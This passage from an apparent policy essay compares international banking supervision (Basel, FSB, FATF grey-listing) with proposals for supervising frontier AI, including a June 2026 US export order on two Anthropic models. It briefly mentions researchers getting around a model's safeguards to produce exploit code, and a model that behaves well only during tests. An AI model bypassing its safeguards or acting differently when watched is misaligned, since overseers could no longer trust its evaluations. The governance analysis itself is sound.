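The scores would be much higher than banks' scores because there are so few frontier developers. A company with shares of 20%, 25%, 30%, 15% and 10% would average 20%, or 2,000 points. A cut-off of 130 would include practically every developer with a noticeable business. Supervisors could set a higher cut-off, or list all the frontier developers and use the score to decide how much attention each one gets.

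More seriously, the score measures only dependence, meaning how much would break if the company's models stopped working. A start-up with no customers could train a model that helps people make biological weapons and still score zero, whereas a bank usually has to be large to cause damage around the world. The list would therefore also need to include companies whose models show dangerous abilities in tests.

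A listed developer would face extra duties instead of a capital surcharge. A company listed because many people depend on it might have to give several months' notice before withdrawing a model. One listed because its model is dangerous would need stronger security and more outside testing.

#### Who hears about a serious incident

Suppose the company discovers that criminals have used its newest model to break into software that hospitals in forty countries rely on. It tells the home supervisor the same day. Within hours, the home supervisor alerts a crisis group made up of the core hosts and their cybersecurity agencies.

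The group should send all hundred governments a warning that names the software and explains how to limit the damage, and national health authorities can pass the warning on to hospitals. It should give the whole college a full account of how the attack works only after the software's maker has fixed the flaw, because an earlier leak would help other attackers.

Members would need to agree in advance on what triggers these steps, for example any theft of a model's weights or any attack on essential services in more than one country. Otherwise they could lose time arguing about whether the incident was serious. They should also know beforehand which hospitals use the model, in case the home supervisor orders the company to switch it off.

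### Depending on Washington or Beijing

This design relies heavily on the home supervisor, which for nearly all frontier developers would be in the United States or China. Banking is much less concentrated. The 29 banks on the FSB's list come from ten countries, and only 13 are American or Chinese. Barclays, a British bank, operates in the United States, and JPMorgan, an American one, operates in Britain. If either country withheld information about its own bank, the other could retaliate by doing the same. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would have no such information to withhold in return.

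The two home governments also have a motive for secrecy that bank supervisors rarely have, because their intelligence agencies may want to exploit flaws that a model finds in widely used software. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. If either government decides not to disclose a flaw, a hospital in Brazil that uses the software could go unwarned.

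The United States and China have built some trust in banking supervision. After the BCCI scandal, Congress made the Federal Reserve judge whether foreign banks were adequately supervised at home. In May 2012 the Fed decided for the first time that a Chinese bank, ICBC, met this standard, and let it buy most of a small American bank. But ICBC wanted to enter the American market, and American officials could refuse. With AI, the host country is usually the one that wants the product. A small country that refused models from countries with inadequate supervision would lose most of the best ones, while the companies might be barely affected.

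The EU and Britain are in a better position than smaller host countries. The EU has a large market and its own legal powers over foreign developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law can reach many of the company's staff and records even though its parent is American. Smaller countries could make joint requests through the college. They could also buy access to released models and test them, but they would need the company's agreement to test a model before release or without its safeguards.

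None of this would help much if the home government caused the problem, as the United States did with its export ban in June. A college might have given the host countries a few days' warning.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies and does not know who is using them, so there is little that even a willing home supervisor can order it to do. The decision to release therefore matters much more than for a model that stays on the company's computers. The home supervisor should test a downloadable model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. It should also give the core hosts time to run their own tests before release, perhaps a month. A host that objects to an ordinary model can try to keep it out of the country later, but keeping out a file that people have already copied is close to impossible.

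After release, authorities can supervise the organisations that use or distribute the model. A bank supervisor can ask a bank how it checked a model, wherever the model came from. Governments could require cloud companies that run the model for customers to watch for misuse and report incidents. No company runs Bitcoin, so governments similarly supervise the exchanges where people buy and sell it. This approach misses a criminal gang that runs a copy of the model on its own machines. The largest models need expensive hardware, which prevents some people from running them, but smaller models keep getting better.

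Downloadable models have one big advantage for host countries. A government that has the weights can test the model as thoroughly as it likes without asking the developer, Washington or Beijing, and no export ban can take its copy away. A ministry that saw foreign users lose access to two models in June might reasonably prefer one it can keep, even though nobody would be obliged to warn it if the model turned out to be dangerous.

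## Checking countries and putting pressure on those that fall short

A host country has little protection if the home supervisor does its job badly. In finance, governments try to deal with this by checking one another's supervisors. The mildest check is a report with recommendations, and the harshest is a public list of countries that fall short, which can cost a listed country a lot of foreign money. The harsh methods have mostly hit small and middle-sized countries, which is a problem for AI because the leading developers are in the United States and China.

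### Reports and grades

In a peer review by the FSB, officials from other member countries question a government about its rules and supervisors, then publish recommendations but no grade. In its February 2024 review of Switzerland, the FSB sensibly urged the country to give its bank supervisor more staff and stronger powers, but this came eleven months after Credit Suisse had failed.

Since 2012, the Basel Committee has had teams of supervisors from other countries compare each member's bank rules with the Basel text and grade them on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. Some members, including China and Switzerland, amended their rules during the assessment. In December 2014, the assessors graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-worst grade, partly because it let banks hold less capital against loans to small businesses. The EU kept that discount and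 later widened it. Grades seem to work well for fixing oversights but less well for changing policies that are popular at home.

The joint assessments by the IMF and the World Bank go deeper, with staff running stress tests on a country's banks and judging how good its supervisors are. They also have less reason to go easy on a country than fellow supervisors, whose own work that country may soon review. The assessments still miss things. A 2006 update described the outlook for Ireland's financial system as positive, four years before the country needed a rescue. The United States did not have a full assessment until 2010, after the crash.

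An AI board could start with reviews like these. The reviewers would ask whether a country has an authority that can demand test results, how many of the authority's staff can run the tests themselves, and what it did after the last serious incident. They would need little confidential information and no access to model weights. If a country has no such authority, its parliament and newspapers could use the report to press for one.

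### How the FATF lists a country

The FATF goes much further in checking how countries fight money laundering. Its 40 Recommendations require countries, among other things, to criminalize laundering and to make banks check who their customers are and report suspicious payments.

Evaluators, mostly officials from other countries, give each country one set of marks for how well its laws and rules meet each of the 40 Recommendations, and another for how well the system works in practice, judged on 11 "immediate outcomes". A country with an excellent law on confiscating criminals' money would get a good legal mark, but a poor one for effectiveness if its courts never confiscated anything. The current round of evaluations, which began with Belgium and Malaysia, puts more emphasis on results, according to the FATF (2025).

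A country with enough bad marks comes under review. In the previous round, this happened if a country had at least 20 of its 40 legal marks in the bottom two grades, or the lowest mark on at least six of the 11 outcomes. The country then normally has a year, called the observation period, to fix its most serious problems. In 2024 the FATF decided to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors. It now reviews the poorest countries only if it thinks they pose a significant risk, and it gives them two years instead of one.

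If the country has not done enough by then, the FATF's members can decide by consensus to put it on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. The country's government commits to an action plan with deadlines. Kuwait and Papua New Guinea joined the list in February 2026, according to the FATF (2026).

To get off the FATF's grey list, a country has to complete its plan and then satisfy visiting inspectors. Algeria and Namibia did so in June 2026 (FATF, 2026). Monaco, on the list since June 2024, had substantially completed its plan by mid-October 2026 and was waiting for a decision (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). The FATF removed it and three other countries on 30 October, but warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

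The black list has only three countries: Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF calls on governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as limiting financial dealings with them. For Myanmar, it asks only for extra checks on customers and payments, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

### Why the list hurts

The FATF has no legal power over banks, and grey-listing does not prohibit any transaction. The harm comes mainly from banks' own decisions.

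Suppose a small bank in a newly listed country pays for its customers' imports from a dollar account at a large New York bank. The account earns the New York bank $200,000 a year. After the listing, the New York bank has to examine more of the payments by hand, which costs $150,000. It also runs a greater risk of being fined if it misses something. It will probably close the account, even if the small bank has done nothing wrong.

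The fines can be large. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay the American authorities $1.9 billion, partly because drug cartels had laundered money through it. For years its American arm had put Mexico in its lowest risk category. A bank that ignored a public warning about a country would find it hard to defend itself.

National and EU authorities add to the pressure. Newsroom America reported that the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American banks to consider the FATF's lists when they review their policies. The European Commission has a mandate to identify high-risk countries, according to its page *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*. It mostly follows the FATF, and EU law then requires banks to make extra checks on dealings with those countries.

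Julia Morse, an American political scientist, calls this "market enforcement". *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, describes how businesses and civil society groups have also used the threat of economic damage to press governments to comply.

### How much it hurts, and whether it works

The damage is hard to measure. Countries get onto the list because of problems in their financial systems, and those same problems may be driving foreign investors away.

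An IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), tried to separate the two. It covers 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, though missing data reduced the main estimate to 81, of which the FATF had grey-listed 28. Kida and Paetzold built 2,842 possible control variables from data such as American interest rates and countries' credit ratings, and used a machine-learning method called lasso to pick the ones that best predicted either capital inflows or grey-listing. They then estimated how far inflows around the time of listing differed from what those variables would predict.

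Inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%). For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, this means $1.9 billion less foreign capital per quarter. During the global financial crisis, only about one in four of the emerging and developing countries had a larger quarterly fall.

I would be wary of the exact figure.

The estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement. With only one quarter on either side, it drops to 4.8%. Quarters close to a grey-listing also make up just 0.7% of the data, so a few countries could strongly influence the result.

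*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) looks more narrowly at how much harm the formal listing adds, since banks often react while an evaluation is still going on. It found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million per quarter for the same $100 billion economy. The harm was concentrated in emerging and developing countries. After a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back, probably because banks find it costly to rebuild relationships.

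Several older studies found less. Kida and Paetzold review work by Kudrle (2009), by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2016), by Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) and by Morse (2019). These studies measured different things, so their results are only roughly comparable:

| Study | Coverage | Result of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
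| Balakina and colleagues | 126 countries, 2000–2015 | No consistent effect on bank inflows; outflows rose |
| Collin and colleagues | Payments between banks' customers, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments to listed countries |
| Morse | 39 countries, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows down about 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows down 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Several sets of data on banking, capital and currency flows | Inflows down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

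Overall, listing probably does reduce the flow of money into poorer countries, but by an uncertain amount.

Governments do respond to listing. Morse's 2019 article also found that listed countries were quicker than others to make financing terrorism a crime in the way the FATF wanted. But passing a criminal law is easier than training investigators and winning cases. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025) argue that listing can trap developing economies in costly cycles of superficial compliance. De Koker and colleagues (2023) link listing to lower development aid and less lending from international institutions. Lagarda and Verastegui, who cite both, note that their own results do not show whether listing reduces money laundering.

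The rules can also give governments an excuse for repression. In 2021 the FATF began a project on the unintended consequences of its standards, including their misuse against charities and other non-profits. A government could misuse international AI standards in a similar way, by citing a duty to control dangerous models to justify banning models that produce text critical of it.

### Certifying countries for AI

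Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, adapted the FATF's approach to AI, also borrowing from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave individual companies to national regulators. It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards and set up the organisation.
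2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. It could, for example, require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation certifies a country that has passed the laws and can reliably enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries. They also refuse to export AI chips and models to them.
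5. After some time, a country has to apply these trade restrictions itself in order to keep its certificate.

The last step deals with a common weakness of sanctions: each country would like the others to bear the cost. A certified country that kept selling chips to an uncertified neighbour would risk losing access to everyone else's markets. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one very large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could unravel.

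The proposal was also meant to make joining attractive. Countries with leading developers would keep their own regulators, so they would not have to show their companies' secrets to foreign inspectors. A poorer country could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf, which would be cheaper than training its own specialists. A small group of countries could start and admit others later.

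The import ban would be the hardest part to enforce, because customs officers cannot easily tell which AI model someone used to write an accounting program. The export ban on chips is more practical, though smugglers still get some through. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. American companies design most of these chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build.

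The United States has already tried to sort countries on its own. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and a third group that included China and Russia could get almost none. Poland and Switzerland were in the middle group, although no international body had assessed how well they supervised AI. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

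### A test of the lever in June 2026

The American order that shut down two of Anthropic's models shows how access to AI can work as leverage. Anthropic had released one of them, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave the other, Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping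 US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the danger was serious. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities.

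On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). American organisations got it back first, while Anthropic was still discussing access for partners abroad. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious ways around the safeguards, and computing power for tests. Some of these commitments built on earlier cooperation.

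The US government therefore has real leverage, and it works much faster than anything the FATF has. In 18 days the government got changes that Britain's testing institute could only have asked for. It also influenced OpenAI, which Wingrove and Metz report limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration.

But the order put pressure on a company and did nothing to improve supervision in other countries. France and Japan lost the models along with everyone else, and neither could have got them back by passing a better law. Certification would at least give a country a way to regain access. It would also be easier to apply than the order, because a company can block users by location more easily than by nationality, although some people would hide their location.

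The United States also acted alone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary system for vetting new models, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Even American companies could not have predicted the government's action from that order. Fortune (2026) noted that the risk of another shutdown remained after access returned.

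This exposes a gap in the plan for certification. Trager and colleagues expect that a country would need a certificate to buy chips and other AI inputs, but that the certificate would probably not be enough, because exporting governments also have other concerns. If the same applied to models, a country could spend two years building a good supervisor, pass the assessment and still lose access to its most useful model without notice. Many governments would then wonder why they should bother. Certification would be more attractive if exporting countries promised to give certified members notice before cutting them off, except in an emergency, and to explain their reasons in confidence. The US government might well refuse to accept these limits.

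Using the lever also makes it weaker over time, because each shutdown gives customers abroad another reason to prefer downloadable models.

### Who would list the United States or China?

The FATF has grey-listed several of its own members, including Iceland, South Africa and Türkiye. It has never listed the United States or China.

In 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest possible mark for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies. Criminals can use companies to hide money. The country's other marks were good enough to keep it off the FATF's list of countries that fall short. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and the FATF raised the mark in 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

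The EU's experience in 2019 is even more discouraging. That February, the European Commission proposed its own list of high-risk places, including Saudi Arabia, Puerto Rico and three other US territories. The US Treasury told American banks that it did not expect them to take the list into account. Three weeks later the EU's member governments unanimously rejected it.

An AI body would find it even harder to list the United States. Under the certification plan, the other members would have to stop importing products that contain American AI, which would immediately hurt their own banks, hospitals and software companies. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, partly for military reasons, so losing a certificate would hurt China less than it would hurt most countries. Gaining one would be worth little to China unless Washington agreed to relax those controls.

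Trager and colleagues recognise that powerful countries have different interests in AI. They suggest reserving seats on the organisation's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries. This would give the United States and China a reason to take part, but it would also let them help judge their own cases.

Certification could still be useful against safe havens. Suppose a developer wants to escape American rules by building a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips in a small, rich country that has no AI supervisor. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands agreed to allow sales of such chips only to certified countries, the host government would have a strong reason to create a supervisor and let outsiders check it. It would have less reason to cooperate if it thought the Americans ignored the same standards at home.

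The milder checks are more realistic for the United States and China. Both have let foreign supervisors grade their bank rules and let the IMF examine their financial sectors. A published grade for AI supervision would not stop either country from allowing a dangerous release. But it would help a Brazilian health ministry choosing between an American and a Chinese model see which government was checking its companies more carefully.

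## Does the comparison between finance and AI hold?

The case for supervising AI as governments supervise banks rests on six premises:

1. Harm crosses borders, so no country can protect itself alone.
2. Each country fears losing business if it alone is strict, so all of them gain from common rules.
3. Firms accept common rules in return for access to markets.
4. The officials involved share expertise and trust one another.
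5. Failures are visible and survivable, so governments can mend the rules afterwards.
6. The activity is mainly commercial, not military.

Cross-border harm and the fear of losing business explain why governments would want common rules. The remaining premises help explain how bodies as weak as the Basel Committee and the FSB could get governments to adopt those rules. AI fits premise 1 at least as well as banking does, but it fits premises 2 to 4 only partly. It fits premises 5 and 6 badly, and those are the ones that allowed financial supervision to develop slowly.

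### Harm that crosses borders

A government can ban a model that writes malicious code, but a criminal abroad can still use the model against that country's hospitals. Ho and colleagues therefore warn that national regulation may fail to control the risks even inside the country that adopts it. AI could also disrupt financial markets if traders who rely on AI models start behaving like a herd, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 (Reuters, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In a Fed report published a few days earlier, 87% of the contacts surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the financial system.

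The premise holds for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. Countries can defend themselves against foreign attacks, for example by fixing vulnerable software and stockpiling vaccines, but these defences work much better with a warning, and the people able to give one are often abroad. A sceptic could answer that most harm from AI is local. If a hospital buys bad diagnostic software, its own government can deal with that. An international board could likewise leave hiring software and homework chatbots to national authorities.

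Harm from AI also spreads differently from harm in banking. A failing bank hurts other banks mainly through loans and contracts, which supervisors can in principle add up beforehand, whereas a hacker using AI can attack victims with whom they have no contract. AI therefore gives governments a stronger reason to cooperate than banking does, but supervising AI companies would cover less of the danger than supervising banks does.

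### The regulator's dilemma

Supervisors want safe banks, but they don't want to drive business to other countries. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) illustrates the conflict with two banks that each hold $100 in assets. Bank A has $5 of capital and Bank B has $2.50. If the shareholders of both want a 50% return, Bank A has to earn $2.50 for them and Bank B only $1.25, so Bank B can charge its customers less. Kapstein found that governments had often loosened their rules to give their own banks a cost advantage, which he called "competitive deregulation".

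Invented figures show how this can trap two countries. Each has a banking industry worth $10 billion a year. A country that is lax while the other is strict takes $4 billion of business from it. Bank failures spread, so each lax country also adds $3 billion to the yearly cost of crises in both countries. The table gives each country's result in billions of dollars:

| | Country B is strict | Country B is lax |
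|---|---|---|
| Country A is strict | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| Country A is lax | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

A does better by being lax whether B is strict ($11 billion instead of $10 billion) or lax ($4 billion instead of $3 billion). B faces the same choice, so both end up lax with $4 billion each, although they could have had $10 billion each by being strict. A common rule solves this problem, provided that each can see whether the other is following the rule, because either would still gain $1 billion by cheating.

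The trap exists only if a country gains more from being lax than it loses at home. If each lax country added $5 billion to the cost of crises in both countries, that loss would exceed the $4 billion of business it gained, and it would choose to be strict whatever its neighbour did. Similarly, a government that expected an AI disaster to hit its own people hard would have a reason to act alone.

The history of the first capital standard fits the dilemma fairly well. According to the Cato Institute, American banks opposed higher capital requirements because they were already struggling against Japanese rivals, and Congress responded by linking the higher requirements to an international agreement.

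#### The rival view: powerful states impose their rules

Capital rules became stricter in the 1980s and 1990s, whereas they should have become weaker if countries had simply been competing for business. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, attributes this to the dominance of two financial centres, the United States and Britain, which could set the rules they wanted at home without much fear of losing business. Once they had, a bank from a laxer country looked risky to its trading partners, so other governments had a reason to copy the standard.

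In the example, this means that business moves towards the strict country. If $2 billion moves, a country that is strict alone gets $9 billion and its lax neighbour gets $5 billion. Both countries then prefer to be strict, so there is no dilemma. Where small countries gain by resisting, as secrecy havens do, Simmons expects the dominant centre to put political pressure on them, often through an international body. The FATF seems to fit this description.

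*The end of an era in international financial regulation?* (Helleiner and Pagliari, 2011) reviews books on the same question by two American political scientists, Daniel Drezner and David Singer. Drezner argues that the United States and the European Union wrote financial standards in small clubs they controlled, then spread those standards by threatening to close their markets. Singer starts from domestic politics, arguing that regulators seek international rules when a shock threatens both the stability of their banks and those banks' competitive position, because tightening rules only at home would weaken that position further. He agrees with Drezner that powerful countries then bring weaker ones into line.

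In *Redistributive Cooperation*, Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue that American politicians proposed the capital accord to solve a problem at home, rather than to benefit everyone. Other countries, they argue, agreed only after the United States had used its market power to make the old arrangement unavailable.

The two views are compatible. The dilemma explains why the United States wanted an agreement, and market power explains much better why Japan accepted one. The role of market power is worrying for AI, because without strict American rules for frontier models, the other members of a technology stability board would have much less to spread and little power to spread it. If the United States did adopt such rules, many other countries would probably follow, and the board could help them do it.

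### Market access

Banks follow foreign rules partly because they need foreign customers and trading partners. Once the main financial centres had adopted the Basel capital rules, banks elsewhere risked "being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions", as the head of Australia's central bank said in a 1995 speech quoted by Simmons. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds that large banks and regulators in low- and lower-middle-income countries also have strong incentives to adopt international standards, because they want a good reputation with investors and foreign regulators.

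AI companies want foreign customers too, though they can sometimes give up a market rather than accept its rules. In July 2024, Meta said it would keep a forthcoming model out of the European Union because it found the regulation there unpredictable. A year later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. A market as big as the EU can evidently get most companies to accept some rules, but Kenya could not do so alone.

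The larger problem is that AI customers have less reason to care about safety. A bank's trading partner loses its own money if the bank fails, so it will pay for reassurance. A law firm that buys access to an AI model cares whether the model works and protects confidential information. But if the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen, the law firm suffers no more than anyone else, so it has little reason to choose a safer but less capable competitor. The market won't change this on its own, but insurers or governments could by requiring important users to buy only from supervised developers.

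Some firms and governments would also pretend to comply. After the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand adopted many international standards on paper without applying them fully. Andrew Walter, whose book Helleiner and Pagliari also review, calls this "mock" compliance. He found it mainly where compliance was expensive for companies and hard for outsiders to check, and both conditions apply to frontier AI.

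### Expertise and trust

For most bank supervisors, the Basel Committee's first meeting, in February 1975, was the first chance to meet their foreign counterparts, according to Herring (2017), in *International Coordination of Financial Supervision*. They disagreed about what capital was and even whether supervisors should examine banks on site. So the fact that AI officials barely know one another today isn't a good reason to give up on a board. They may come to trust one another through regular meetings.

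Herring draws on political science for five conditions that make international cooperation more likely. AI meets them unevenly:

| Condition | Banking in 1975 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few countries need to agree | A dozen countries had about 90% of international banking | Two rival countries have nearly all the developers |
| They want the same thing | All feared bank failures | Some want models held back, others want access or a lead |
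| They agree on what a policy would do | All regulated capital and saw it as a buffer against losses | Experts disagree about which safeguards work |
| They have institutions to build on | Central bank governors had met monthly in Basel for decades | The testing institutes' network dates from 2024 and excludes China |
| Experts have influence at home | Few politicians followed such a technical subject | Presidents and prime ministers intervene directly |

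Agreement about what a policy would do seems especially important. Herring points to public health, where countries all wanted to stop epidemics but took nearly a century to cooperate properly against contagious diseases. They disagreed about which measures worked, so they exchanged information and agreed on how to classify diseases long before they could agree on what to do in an outbreak. The AI safety institutes, which are comparing methods, are at a similar early stage.

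Trust between supervisors is limited, even when they have long worked together. In 1995 a trader at the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank, confessed to hiding losses for eleven years. According to Herring, the Japanese authorities waited about two months after learning of this before telling the Americans, although both countries had belonged to the Basel Committee from the start. American regulators later expelled Daiwa. Supervisors often delay sharing bad news because they fear leaks or because a foreign authority might act before they are ready. An AI supervisor who had just learned that someone had stolen a model would be tempted to delay for the same reasons.

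Scholars disagree about how much such networks change their members. Tony Porter, a political scientist, argues that years of technical discussion shape how regulators see their interests. Helleiner and Pagliari note that Kapstein was more cautious, because officials still answered to politicians at home and also disagreed on technical questions. The Daiwa case supports Kapstein's view.

### Failures that governments can see and survive

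When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the world knew within hours. Millions of people lost their jobs in the crisis that followed, but by December 2010 the Basel Committee had published the first version of Basel III. Governments had time to fix the rules because the damage, though enormous, was mostly financial. Central banks can create money and lend it, and deposit insurers can give people their savings back. According to Herring, markets calmed after the Herstatt bank failed only when the Group of Ten's central banks announced that they had money available to lend.

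AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. Nobody can recall published model weights or bring back people killed by an engineered disease. Some failures would also be hard to detect. A company may not notice that a spy has copied its model, and a model that behaves well only during tests would look safe until it was in use.

Failures in finance can also stay hidden, as BCCI's fraud did for years. Many AI failures will be small, such as an agent that deletes a company's records or a chatbot that leaks private data. Supervisors could learn from these as they learned from Barings, a British bank that collapsed in February 1995 after a trader in Singapore had concealed his losses for two years. Regulators trying to coordinate their response could not find the responsible authority in some countries. That May, officials from 16 countries met in Windsor and agreed on how to cooperate in the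 next emergency.

This defence works for dangers that grow gradually. It is much weaker if a new model can suddenly do something its predecessor could not, because there may have been no small accidents to serve as warnings. Bank supervisors have usually tightened their rules after a disaster. For the worst AI risks, a board would need to persuade governments to act on a test result or a near miss, when companies can still plausibly say nothing has gone wrong.

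### Commercial and military use

The countries that founded the Basel Committee were American allies or neutrals such as Sweden and Switzerland. The Soviet Union had no seat, and China joined only in 2009. No member could gain a military advantage by letting its banks hold less capital. Frontier AI could give a country such an advantage, because a model that helps a hospital find and fix flaws in its software can also find flaws in an enemy's air defences.

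The military value of AI can remove the gain from cooperation. In the payoff table, suppose that Country A leads in AI, values its lead at $7 billion a year, and expects to keep it only if neither country adopts strict rules. Country A then gets $11 billion when both are lax and $10 billion when both are strict, so it would turn down the common rule even if it fully trusted Country B. Peer reviews and inspections can't solve this, because they only reassure countries that already want an agreement.

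Rivals sometimes agree to limit dangerous technology. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Two decades later, both countries backed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and saw an advantage in limiting the further spread of nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing could reach a similar view of AI, for example that neither wants terrorists to have a model that can design pathogens. But that would support only a narrow agreement on a few shared dangers, not the broad commitments that FSB members make.

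Governments could also exclude military AI from supervision. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which governs international aviation, covers civil aircraft but not military ones. An AI board could likewise cover only models that companies sell to the public. It would then miss any AI that a government used in secret, and a home supervisor might still classify what it knew about the commercial version. Still, a country might discuss how it tests a chatbot before release even if it would never discuss its weapons.

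Geopolitics affects finance too. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, and the Bank for International Settlements suspended the Russian central bank. The remaining members continued to work together on banking supervision. But an AI board that lost either the United States or China would be missing one of the two countries that matter most.

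### The pace of change

Five years would be quick for an international negotiation over bank capital rules. A five-year negotiation over AI that began in December 2021 would have started before ChatGPT existed, and would probably have produced rules for AI systems that few people still use.

Soft law suits a fast-changing field better than treaties do, as Simmons argues. But soft law has been quick only compared with treaties, and AI is changing faster than banking did.

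Financial officials have moved fast when they already had the powers they needed. On 8 October 2008, 23 days after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, six central banks, including the Bank of Canada under Mark Carney, cut interest rates together. Their governors knew one another well, and none needed a new law or an agreed standard to act. To respond to a danger that no written rule covers, an AI board would need members with similarly broad powers, which few AI officials have.

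### Did financial supervision work?

International supervisors have repeatedly discovered a gap when a bank fell through it:

| Failure | What it exposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Herstatt, 1974 | Supervisors had no habit of consulting one another | Basel Committee and the Concordat |
| Banco Ambrosiano, 1982 | Nobody supervised the Italian bank's Luxembourg holding company | Revised Concordat, 1983 |
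| BCCI, 1991 | No authority supervised the whole group | Minimum standards, 1992 |
| Barings, 1995 | Market regulators could not coordinate in an emergency | Windsor Declaration, 1995 |
| The crash of 2007–09 | Banks had too little capital and cash | FSB, 2009; Basel III, from 2010 |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | A bank could meet the rules and still lose its customers | Swiss proposals for stricter rules |

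The case of Banco Ambrosiano is discouraging because the Concordat of 1975 was meant to leave no bank unsupervised. In 1982, Luxembourg did not classify the group's holding company there as a bank, although it had raised more than half a billion dollars from banks, and the country's secrecy laws kept Italian supervisors from examining it. By 1991, BCCI had exploited similar gaps.

#### 2008 and Credit Suisse

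The crash of 2007–09 counts more heavily against the system, because some of the banks that failed were meeting its rules. In 2004 the five largest American investment banks, including Lehman, came under capital rules modelled on Basel II. The European Union had threatened to make them set up European holding companies unless a competent authority supervised each group as a whole. The Securities and Exchange Commission took on the job, though it had no experience of it. According to Herring, the banks found they had more capital than the new rules required and quickly borrowed more, but other researchers doubt the rule change made much difference. Five days before it filed for bankruptcy, Lehman reported a capital ratio of about 11%, well above the minimum.

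Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, got permission in June 2007 to use its own risk models under Basel II. Its required capital fell, and in July it raised its dividend. By September customers were queuing to take out their savings. The immediate problem was a shortage of cash, and the Basel rules at the time set no minimum for how much cash a bank had to hold.

The rules had also become hard to check. The 1988 accord ran to 27 pages. Herring cites an estimate by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England that a large bank might need more than 200 million calculations to work out its capital under Basel II.

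Credit Suisse failed under the improved rules. Its main capital ratio was 14.1% at the end of 2022, far above the minimum, but customers had pulled out more than 100 billion francs in three months. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss authorities said the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later they announced its sale to UBS.

#### The defence

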